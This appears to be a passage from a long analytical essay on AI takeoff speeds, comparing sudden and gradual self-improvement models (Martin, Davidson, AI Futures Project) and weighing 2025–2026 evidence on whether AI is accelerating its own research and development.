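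That is a large lead, but the two paths are not growing at the same rate today. The growth rate is c + f(I) × I. At the start of the gradual path, people contribute 0.7 and AI adds 0.18, so capability is growing at 0.88, about a quarter faster than on the sudden path. The two rates should match if the comparison is to start both paths from the same present.

Lowering c to 0.518 on the gradual path makes people's effort and AI's help add up to 0.70 at the start, the same as on the sudden path.

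| | Sudden, c = 0.7 | Gradual, c = 0.7 | Gradual, c = 0.518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the start | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Capability reaches 2 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Capability reaches 3 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Capability reaches 4, the threshold | 1.98 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Capability runs away | 2.21 | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| Time from threshold to runaway | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The gradual path's lead at the threshold shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.89 to 0.69 units of time. At a growth rate of 0.70, capability doubles in 0.99 units, so one unit is about one doubling at today's pace. If capability now doubles every year, the sudden path reaches the threshold in two years and the gradual path in just under 16 months. If it doubles every five years, the gradual path arrives about three and a half years earlier than the sudden one.

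The gradual path is still ahead because its growth rate starts at 0.70 and rises as AI helps more, while the sudden path stays at 0.70 until the threshold. The gradual path must therefore reach every level up to the threshold first, for any ordinary value of d. An example in *Superintelligence 6* shows the same effect with two projects that start out growing equally fast. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other gets most of its help from the rest of the world. The self-reliant project reaches runaway growth much sooner because a larger share of its growth feeds back into itself.

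The matched paths still differ in where today's growth comes from. On the gradual path, AI contributes 0.18 of the 0.70, or about 26% of current progress, and on the sudden path it contributes nothing. We can't distinguish the paths from growth figures alone, but we could by measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research. If AI's real contribution today is much smaller than 26%, this example overstates the lead.

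Martin's equation also gives both paths the same threshold. This is a fair way to measure how AI's early help changes the date, but it leaves out Yudkowsky's objection that people who expect a jump often think there is less left to build. Starting from 1 with c = 0.7, a sudden path with threshold K runs away at ln(K + 0.7)/0.7. If its threshold were 2 instead of 4, it would run away at 1.42, before the matched gradual path at 1.58. The two would tie if the sudden path's threshold were about 2.3. So someone who believes in sudden takeoff can accept everything in the table and still expect the earlier date, provided that the crucial insight is available to a system only about twice as capable as today's.

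### How long the takeoff lasts

In this example, the gradual takeoff is hardly longer than the sudden one when measured from the threshold. If capability doubles every year, the gradual path takes about three and a half months (0.29 years) to go from there to runaway, and the sudden path takes just under three months (0.23 years).

The difference is small because AI on the gradual path is already contributing a great deal when it reaches the threshold. By then, capability is growing at about 2.5, more than three times its starting rate. On the sudden path, growth jumps from 0.7 to 4.7 at the threshold, so that path finishes slightly sooner.

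The result changes if we count from an earlier event, the "crossover", which is Bostrom's term for the point after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. On the matched gradual path, AI reaches the crossover at a capability of just under 2, when t is about 0.82, and runs away 0.77 later. On the sudden path, the crossover and the threshold coincide, and the runaway comes only 0.23 later. The gradual takeoff therefore lasts more than three times as long, and people can watch AI driving its own progress throughout. But the extra time comes before the threshold and doesn't delay the runaway.

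If the count starts when capability reaches 2, less time is left on the gradual path (0.75) than on the sudden one (1.22). Someone who needed a system of that level to do useful safety research would therefore have longer to work with it if takeoff were sudden. But in the sudden case that system would contribute nothing to AI research, and the model doesn't show whether it would help with safety research.

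### What the model leaves out

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the risks from advanced AI, lists conditions for AI software to improve itself explosively. Improvements must not get steeply harder to find, there must be no ceiling just above human level, and progress must depend more on intelligence than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. Martin's equation assumes all of these.

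A ceiling on capability matters least to the comparison. Nothing physical can reach infinity, and Bostrom wrote that his assumptions would fail as a system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an infinity in such a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. In the matched runs, going from a capability of 100 to infinity takes about 0.01 on either path, so a ceiling at 100 would leave the dates almost unchanged. A ceiling just above 4 would prevent the runaway but still let the gradual path reach the threshold first.

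Diminishing returns matter more. The equation assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better, based on the long exponential growth of computing speed under supposedly constant effort. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, points out that companies have put more and more resources into making chips. He cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, which found that in industries whose costs fell exponentially, production doubled faster than costs halved. If growing effort explains the progress, there is less reason to think that the work got easier.

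This assumption greatly changes the form of the equation. Hoffman shows that when AI does most of the work, constant difficulty gives ordinary exponential growth, without any runaway. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, progress is steady and doesn't accelerate. Benthall reaches the same result for rising difficulty, and suggests that difficulty would rise because a system will find the easiest improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest.

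Benthall also argues that some limits are inherent in predicting the world. A system can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or faster than its hardware allows, and it has to interact with the world to get better data. He concludes that people worried about an intelligence explosion should focus elsewhere. This is a good argument against an explosion caused by a program improving itself in isolation, but AI companies buy hardware and collect data all the time. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive.

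To estimate how diminishing returns affect the dates, suppose that AI's help adds f(I) to the growth rate instead of f(I) × I. Growth then speeds up and settles at a faster exponential rate, with no runaway. With today's growth again matched at 0.70, the gradual path reaches a capability of 4 at 1.73 and the sudden path at 1.98, so the gradual path's lead falls from 0.69 to 0.25. The sudden path overtakes at a capability of roughly 20, because matching today's growth left the gradual path with less human effort. Gradual progress in this version therefore delays the most capable systems slightly, even though it brings the threshold closer.

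The evidence doesn't settle which version is closer to the truth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), examines how far the process would go before it fizzled out. It gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one, which would be a dramatic acceleration but far short of a curve that goes to infinity.

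More effort may also not speed up progress proportionally. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around the start of the 1980s, but *Superintelligence 6* finds surprisingly little relationship between that funding and the technology's progress. This is only one example, and the notes didn't examine it further. But if AI's help were as weakly related to progress, both the extra speed on the gradual path and the explosion on the sudden one would be smaller.

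The equation also lets improvements feed back instantly. In practice, somebody has to design a new system, train it and test it before it can help to build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't run away unless the time for one round of this loop, which it calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example where capability doubles every year, the sudden path goes from the threshold to infinity in less than three months, which might not be long enough for one round of training. A realistic delay would probably stretch the period after the threshold on both paths, so the figures of 0.29 and 0.23 are poor estimates of how long people would have, even if the equation is right about which path reaches the threshold first.

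A model that treats capability as a single number leaves out other delays. Hoffman gives an AI project two inputs, software that the AI can improve and hardware that it has to buy. In his simplest case, the project does best by spending half its effort earning money for hardware, which ties its progress to the wider economy. METR (2026), in a note on the economics of AI improving AI, lists several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and the possibility that AI's gains are specific to research and development. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It considers the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its own model. Martin's f(I) represents much the same relationship, and he chose its shape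 because he assumed that self-improvement would develop like most other technologies.

MIRI replies to complaints about the single number that it is only a simplification, and that a profile of many abilities could improve itself in the same way. This supports the possibility of an explosion, but working out a preparation window requires knowing when particular abilities arrive. K is the level at which AI becomes good at improving AI, and the danger threshold may be somewhere else. If AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 2, the matched gradual path gets there only 0.15 time units before the sudden one. At 3, the lead is 0.42, and at 4 it is 0.69. With yearly doublings, people would have about two months less to prepare on the gradual path if the threshold is 2, and about eight months less if it is 4.

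## Judging from today's systems how close the threshold is

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, used to think that a slower takeoff meant transformative AI would arrive earlier, because useful early AI would speed up the economy and AI development with it. In 2020 he noticed that people who expect a gradual takeoff can also argue that it will arrive late. On their view, AI can't be close to human level because it hasn't yet done some easier thing, such as earning a trillion dollars a year or matching the competence of a bee. People who expect a sudden takeoff don't think anything so visible has to come first, so they can't take its absence as a sign that human-level AI is far off.

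He concluded that a gradual takeoff makes powerful AI arrive earlier but is evidence that it will arrive later. He thought that, on balance, an argument for sudden takeoff should make us expect powerful AI sooner. This would explain why the people he knew who expected a slow takeoff also tended to expect a late one. Yudkowsky had the same pattern in mind when he objected to giving slow and sudden takeoff the same end date (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

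Both halves of the conclusion can be true because one is about AI progress and the other is about what a forecaster knows. If a company starts using its own models for research, it reaches the threshold sooner, though the threshold stays where it was. If a forecaster reads a good argument for gradual takeoff, AI itself doesn't change, but she learns that some large effects still lie between today's systems and the dangerous ones, so she should predict a later date.

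### Raising the threshold in the growth model

Martin's growth model gives both paths the same self-improvement threshold, K, so it captures only the causal half. Martin replied to Shlegeris that he had been comparing different ways the world could be, rather than different states of knowledge about it. We know how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving, he wrote, but we don't know K, and someone who expects a gradual takeoff should also expect a higher K. He suggested letting K vary with how abrupt the takeoff is. He wasn't sure how to measure the effect, but he thought Shlegeris was probably right that it outweighed the gradual path's lead.

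One test of this keeps the sudden path's threshold at 4 and raises the gradual path's to 8. With d = 0.5 as before, AI now adds only 0.03 to growth at the start, so people's effort has to be 0.67 for both paths to start at a rate of 0.70.

| | Sudden, K = 4 | Gradual, K = 4 | Gradual, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of growth at the start | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Capability reaches 4 | 1.98 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
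| Path reaches its own threshold | 1.98 | 1.29 | 2.10 |
| Capability runs away | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.23 |

If the threshold is doubled, the gradual path no longer leads. If capability now doubles every year, the gradual path reaches its threshold about six weeks after the sudden path reaches its own, and runs away about nine days later. With a threshold above 8, the gradual path would be even further behind.

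Suppose, though, that a catastrophe requires a fixed ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, which AI has at a capability of 4. In the second row, the gradual path still reaches that level first, by about three months. The higher K delays the runaway, but the gradual path can still be ahead at lower levels of capability. The danger is also later only if the effects that haven't appeared yet are ones that come before the dangerous ability.

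The model gives no reason for someone who expects a gradual takeoff to set K at 8 rather than 5 or 20. Measuring how much of today's progress already comes from AI, the figure in the top row, would help narrow down K.

### A worked example with probabilities

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the absence of large effects can reverse a forecast. Of 1,000 possible worlds, half have a gradual takeoff and half have a sudden one. Early AI speeds up research in the gradual worlds, so AI crosses the danger threshold within three years in 60% of them, compared with only 40% of the sudden ones.

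Suppose we see no large effects from AI in the economy. That would be surprising in a gradual world close to danger, so we assume a 20% chance of it there, compared with 90% in a gradual world where danger is further off and 95% in any sudden world.

| Kind of world | Before looking | Still possible after seeing no large effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, danger within three years | 300 | 60 |
| Gradual, danger later | 200 | 180 |
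| Sudden, danger within three years | 200 | 190 |
| Sudden, danger later | 300 | 285 |

Of the 240 gradual worlds that remain, 60 (25%) have danger within three years. Of the 475 sudden worlds, 190 do, which is still 40%. The sudden worlds are now more urgent than the gradual ones, the reverse of the order before looking at today's systems.

For someone who doesn't know whether takeoff will be gradual, the chance of danger within three years falls from 50% to 35%, but the chance of a gradual takeoff also falls, from 50% to 34%. The second change makes the first less reassuring, because it means takeoff is more likely to come without warning.

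The reversal depends heavily on the 20% chance that a gradual world close to danger would show no large effects. At 40%, the two kinds of world would be equally urgent, and above that the gradual worlds would be more urgent again. In a similar estimate, Davidson put the chance at about 15% that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy, though he called this figure especially shaky.

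However, his estimate is about the moment when danger arrives, and a forecaster wants to know what she would see some years earlier. If large effects always came first, but only two years before the danger, their absence today would rule out danger in the next two years and give no information about the third. Shlegeris's argument is therefore much stronger if takeoff is long and gentle, as Hanson expected, than if it is smooth but lasts three years.

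### Davidson's model of investment, hardware and software

Davidson's model is the most detailed attempt to work out how long that warning would be. It measures AI by the "effective compute" used to train it, which is the number of arithmetic operations adjusted for how good the algorithms are. The report that Open Philanthropy published breaks this into a product:

effective compute = quality of software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

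Davidson's central guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. AI able to do 20% of them would take about 10,000 times fewer. He measures takeoff as the time between those two levels. AI counts as able to do a task only if handing it over would be profitable, companies could rearrange their work to do so within a year, and there are enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone now doing it.

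All three parts of the product feed back into one another. When AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its value. After that, the share of the world's chips devoted to the largest training run triples each year until it hits a cap, and the labour and equipment going into hardware research grow at about 17% a year instead of 4%. AI also takes over more of the research itself. If it does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the field's output. With abundant AI labour the gain might be eightfold, but the tasks that still need people limit it. AI also makes the world economy larger, so there is more money for chips.

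Davidson estimated the length of takeoff in stages. A rough calculation with human investment alone gives eight years, and a more careful version with more bottlenecks gives 12. Adding AI's help with research and production cuts that to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, and the median fell to 2.9 years.

Part of that last drop comes from reasoning like Shlegeris's. When Davidson was writing, AI earned between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, which suggested that it could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. So he discarded and redrew any set of inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This reduced the median gap between the 20% and 100% levels from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. If the gap were very wide, AI at the 20% level would be so much easier to build that some of its effects should already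 have been visible. The absence of large effects therefore made takeoff look faster, as it did in the invented example.

### Why early arrival goes with a fast takeoff

Davidson reran the simulations with a much lower training requirement, centred on 10^31 operations. He also gave his own odds for each case, adjusted for things the model leaves out.

| | About 10^36 operations | About 10^31 operations |
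|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI can automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median takeoff in the simulations | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Davidson's odds of a takeoff under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If transformative AI arrives early, takeoff is also fast, contrary to the slogan "slower means sooner." One reason is that a lower requirement leaves less room for a gap between the 20% level and the 100% level. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, so a requirement of 10^31 was only about three million times higher, and that gap has to fit within this range. The other reason is that if AI turns out to be easy, companies will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can cover much of the remaining distance just by buying or renting more.

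But in Davidson's model, a slower takeoff does bring full automation earlier if the training requirement for full automation stays fixed. A wider gap between that requirement and the one for moderately useful AI then means that moderately useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the remaining work. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

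Whether a slow takeoff suggests an early date depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. If she knew how hard the most capable AI was to build and wondered only how useful its predecessors would be, she should associate a slow takeoff with an early date. In practice she knows neither, and Davidson found that the first, the training requirement, affects the length of takeoff more than any other input does. So she should expect an early arrival and a fast takeoff to go together. The worlds with the fewest years to prepare before takeoff also tend to have the fewest years during it.

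The model's numbers are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Alexander, who tried the interactive version for Astral Codex Ten, found that the date moved easily when he changed the training requirement. The acceleration was harder to remove. It disappeared if extra researchers hardly helped or if bottlenecks dominated completely. It also disappeared under the model's "conservative" preset, for reasons he couldn't work out. The model also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effort, although Davidson sees about a 6% chance of a large jump somewhere around human level. And because it forecasts how much work AI can do, it can't be used to predict when AI will become dangerously good at deception or persuasion.

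### Newer joint forecasts of date and speed

Since then, Kokotajlo and his colleagues have built the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) on different evidence, the length of coding task that AI can complete, as METR measures it. The model extrapolates from this to an "automated coder" able to replace a company's whole coding staff, then simulates progress from there to superintelligence. The speed of that progress depends largely on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, because a company with unlimited coders would still run short of computing power for its experiments.

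In this model too, a fast takeoff is more likely when a superhuman coder arrives early. In 17% of all simulations, AI's improving taste would by itself make each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share is 35%. Some settings make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, so the superhuman coder arrives sooner and the takeoff that follows is faster.

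This is weaker confirmation of Davidson's result than it seems. The forecasters assumed that fast improvement in coding tends to come with fast improvement in taste, and Davidson assumed that a low training requirement tends to come with a small gap. Both assumptions are reasonable, but each builds some of the correlation into the model. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. He points out that if AI takes a long time to arrive, the world will have accumulated vast computing power by then. The first method to succeed will probably use it wastefully, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement, so late arrival could bring the fastest takeoff.

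Eli Lifland, who works on the model with Kokotajlo, gave separate odds for takeoff length. In his simulations, there was a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making hardware and the wider economy. When Filan (2026) asked him again in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he gave a median of two years and a one-in-five chance of ten years or more.

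Lifland also warned against estimating the length of takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. His median date for an automated coder was about 2032, and his median for AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything was about 2035. Yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The difference between two medians can differ from the median gap when a few outcomes are very late. Suppose that the first milestone is equally likely to come in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and that the second has a two-thirds chance of following one year after the first, whenever that is, and a one-third chance of following ten years after. The median gap is one year, but the median date for the second milestone is 2038, six years after the median for the first. Subtracting published medians can therefore easily overstate how much time the forecaster expects people to have between the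 milestones.

These forecasts change quickly and depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026, the group began to count the time needed to retrain a model after each software improvement, which made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower. METR objects that a single setting, which governs whether longer tasks become progressively easier for AI to master, can shift the forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Evidence about which effects AI is already having is therefore very useful.

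### Which early effects have appeared

Davidson's simulations predict world output on the way to full automation, so they can be compared with the economy of late 2026. The doubling times below are his medians, and the growth rates follow from them.

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
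| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

World output is still growing at roughly 3% a year, which in the table corresponds to full automation being about ten years away or more. But Davidson says the table's growth rates are too high, because his model has no delay between developing AI and using it. If the economy ran five years behind what AI could do, today's growth would be just as compatible with full automation in 2031. He expected long delays in practice, with AI taking about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. He also thought AI able to kill everyone could plausibly arrive before AI was adding $10 trillion a year to output.

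Other early effects have arrived, some earlier than predicted. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034. By mid-2023 Alexander already thought that was far too late, and AI companies' revenue and spending on chips have grown enormously since. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, report that AI is speeding up their work. One participant in the old debates revisited the 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano and judged that Christiano had done slightly better, because he predicted more revenue and investment before human-level AI and a smoother improvement in coding. But the participant found it hard to be sure, since Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

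The effects that have appeared are the ones closest to AI development, where Davidson expected the least delay. The missing ones depend on thousands of other firms changing how they work. We would expect this pattern if the threshold were near and the wider economy slow to adopt AI. We would also expect it if the threshold were distant and investors, who pay for what they think AI will do later, were very optimistic. In the invented example, seeing no large effects left a 35% chance of danger within three years, whereas seeing them would have raised it to 88%. Two people who accept those odds could still disagree sharply in late 2026 if only one of them counts a boom inside the AI industry as a large effect.

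In a 2025 LessWrong exchange on the same question, one commenter argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't started, since world output hadn't doubled and AI had had no discernible effect on it. The commenter added that there had been little chance to learn whether takeoff would be slow. Another thought it had begun under conditions that nobody had modelled. The second commenter said that people used to treat takeoff as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, but developers had produced systems that beat most people at some things, fell short at others, and were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

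The first commenter replied that Christiano's claim had always been about impact, and that weaker AI clearly hadn't transformed the world yet. Anyone who thinks takeoff has begun, or expects superintelligence within a few years, is therefore predicting what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

Suppose world output begins its first one-year doubling in late 2028. To pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, output would have to double over the four years before that. Two of those years have already passed with growth of about 3% a year, so the world economy would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two. Someone who expects superintelligence that soon can still believe that AI's capabilities will rise smoothly, but can't also count on several years of visible economic upheaval as a warning to everyone else.

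## Checking whether useful AI speeds up AI development

The boom in the AI industry since 2022 shortens the preparation window only if it makes the next systems arrive sooner. Useful products could do this by bringing in money to buy the chips that train better models, and useful models could do it by carrying out some of the research that improves their successors. The money has been coming in since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but AI's contribution to research became large enough to measure only in the past year or so.

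### Money, chips and training

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. Growth that large in under seven weeks would be very unusual, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures comes from audited accounts.

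Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Both figures include spending on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors finance most of the companies' budgets, based on their expectations for the future. A useful product helps persuade investors, though an impressive demonstration might too.

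It is harder to show that the money made computing power grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, which would be nearly fivefold a year. Data on training runs since 2024 are scarce.

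Training runs began growing 12 years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's revenue can't have started the growth. Actual and expected revenue probably sustained it once training became expensive. A company can pay for a $10 million training run out of its research budget. If the cost rises 2.5-fold a year, a run costs about $1 billion five years later, and whoever funds it has to believe the product will sell.

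The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Training compute growth of 4.5-fold a year would then add roughly 10 points a year (6.5 × ln 4.5). They also assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which would add another 7. The total of 17 points a year is a little above the 14 that Epoch AI measured for the best models between September 2024 and September 2026.

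On these figures, bigger training runs account for more than half of recent progress. Davidson similarly guessed in 2023 that software had driven about half of the previous five years' progress.

Nobody knows how fast training compute would have grown without ChatGPT's success. If it had only doubled each year from the end of 2022, and algorithms had improved as before, the best models at the end of 2026 would be about 21 points behind where the calculation now puts them. That gap equals about 15 months of progress at the faster pace.

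However, that slower world might not have lasted. As Second Thoughts points out, before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs for AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. Under these conditions, another company's product would probably have set off the same rush before long, and ChatGPT may have brought today's models forward by only a few months.

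Spending also speeds up AI development less when suppliers can't keep up. If makers of memory chips can't expand production as fast as orders grow, extra money raises the price of memory instead of adding computing power. A finished data centre can't run without electricity. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

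Chip shortages would slow research as well as training. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

### Research done by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

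Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

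As in Davidson's model, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speedup. If AI made 80% of a job ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the job would go only five times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Surveys suggest that AI makes technical staff much more productive, but they are a weak guide to how much. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would be without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median answers were that AI tools made people three times faster but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.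 METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

Controlled trials have found smaller effects. METR (2026) timed open-source programmers on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning programmers and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result clearly ruled out no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the later trial missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most. None of these trials used the models that AI companies now have.

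In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, which found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities.

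The futurist Ramez Naam is less impressed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he points out that Anthropic's data show no case of AI completing research and development entirely by itself. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark trends implied that a recent model would do so on tasks of about four hours. Naam admits that the research tasks differ from the benchmark tasks, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

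This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme, but weaker evidence against a speed-up, because AI can save time without working alone. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes might still finish a week's work in a day.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that each improvement in AI helps research enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

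return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the first quantity at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the 6.5 from the earlier calculation. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

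To estimate the actual gain, they spread the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% a point, compounded, so the loop is about 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be. They stress that the estimate is very rough and that the gain per point has probably been rising.

Naam's estimate is much lower. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts the staff survey. If the true gain over those 16 points was 1.5-fold instead of fourfold, each point added only about 2.5%, and the loop would have to be six times stronger.

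Newer survey results suggest the opposite. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, the doubling would meet the 15% condition if the newer model is less than about five points better than Mythos 5. But the figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and research effort also depends on the chips available for experiments, which don't double when engineers become twice as productive.

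The condition is easier to meet in a fuller version of the model, where better AI also raises income, which pays for more computing power and data. The strengths of the loops add up, so if the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the money loops would have to supply the other 0.4 to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated the money loops, but they expect the larger economic ones to work more slowly.

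A further reason for doubt appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem within a few years. The comparison suits tasks such as making code faster, where a computer can check the answer with little computation, but it suits designing a new model less well because testing the design may require an expensive training run.

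AI might therefore speed up progress in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, without speeding up progress in broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will have to learn many tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. Cotra, his co-author, worries that companies will use AI almost entirely on their own research until it is general enough to need little of that learning. Narayanan said that he would change his mind substantially if AI companies were rapidly handing broad decisions to their own systems. The 26% figure suggests a step in that direction, but it covers research and development rather than the running of a company.

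Gradual progress can bring danger closer without a self-sustaining loop, as in the version of Martin's model that has no runaway. The pace of progress doesn't show whether a loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before acceleration is visible.

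### Whether the curve has bent

AI progress sped up in 2024. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete, as METR measures it, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three. On those three, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

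AI's help with research probably contributed little to that first bend, since AI was still slowing programmers down in METR's trial in early 2025. Epoch points to several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power spent on each answer.

It is less clear whether progress has sped up again. The best scores on Epoch's index rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 and have kept roughly that pace. METR's task lengths can't settle the question, because the newest models are at or beyond the limit of what its tasks can measure. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos looked like a jump, but it was one model, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump.

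The strongest evidence for a second bend comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

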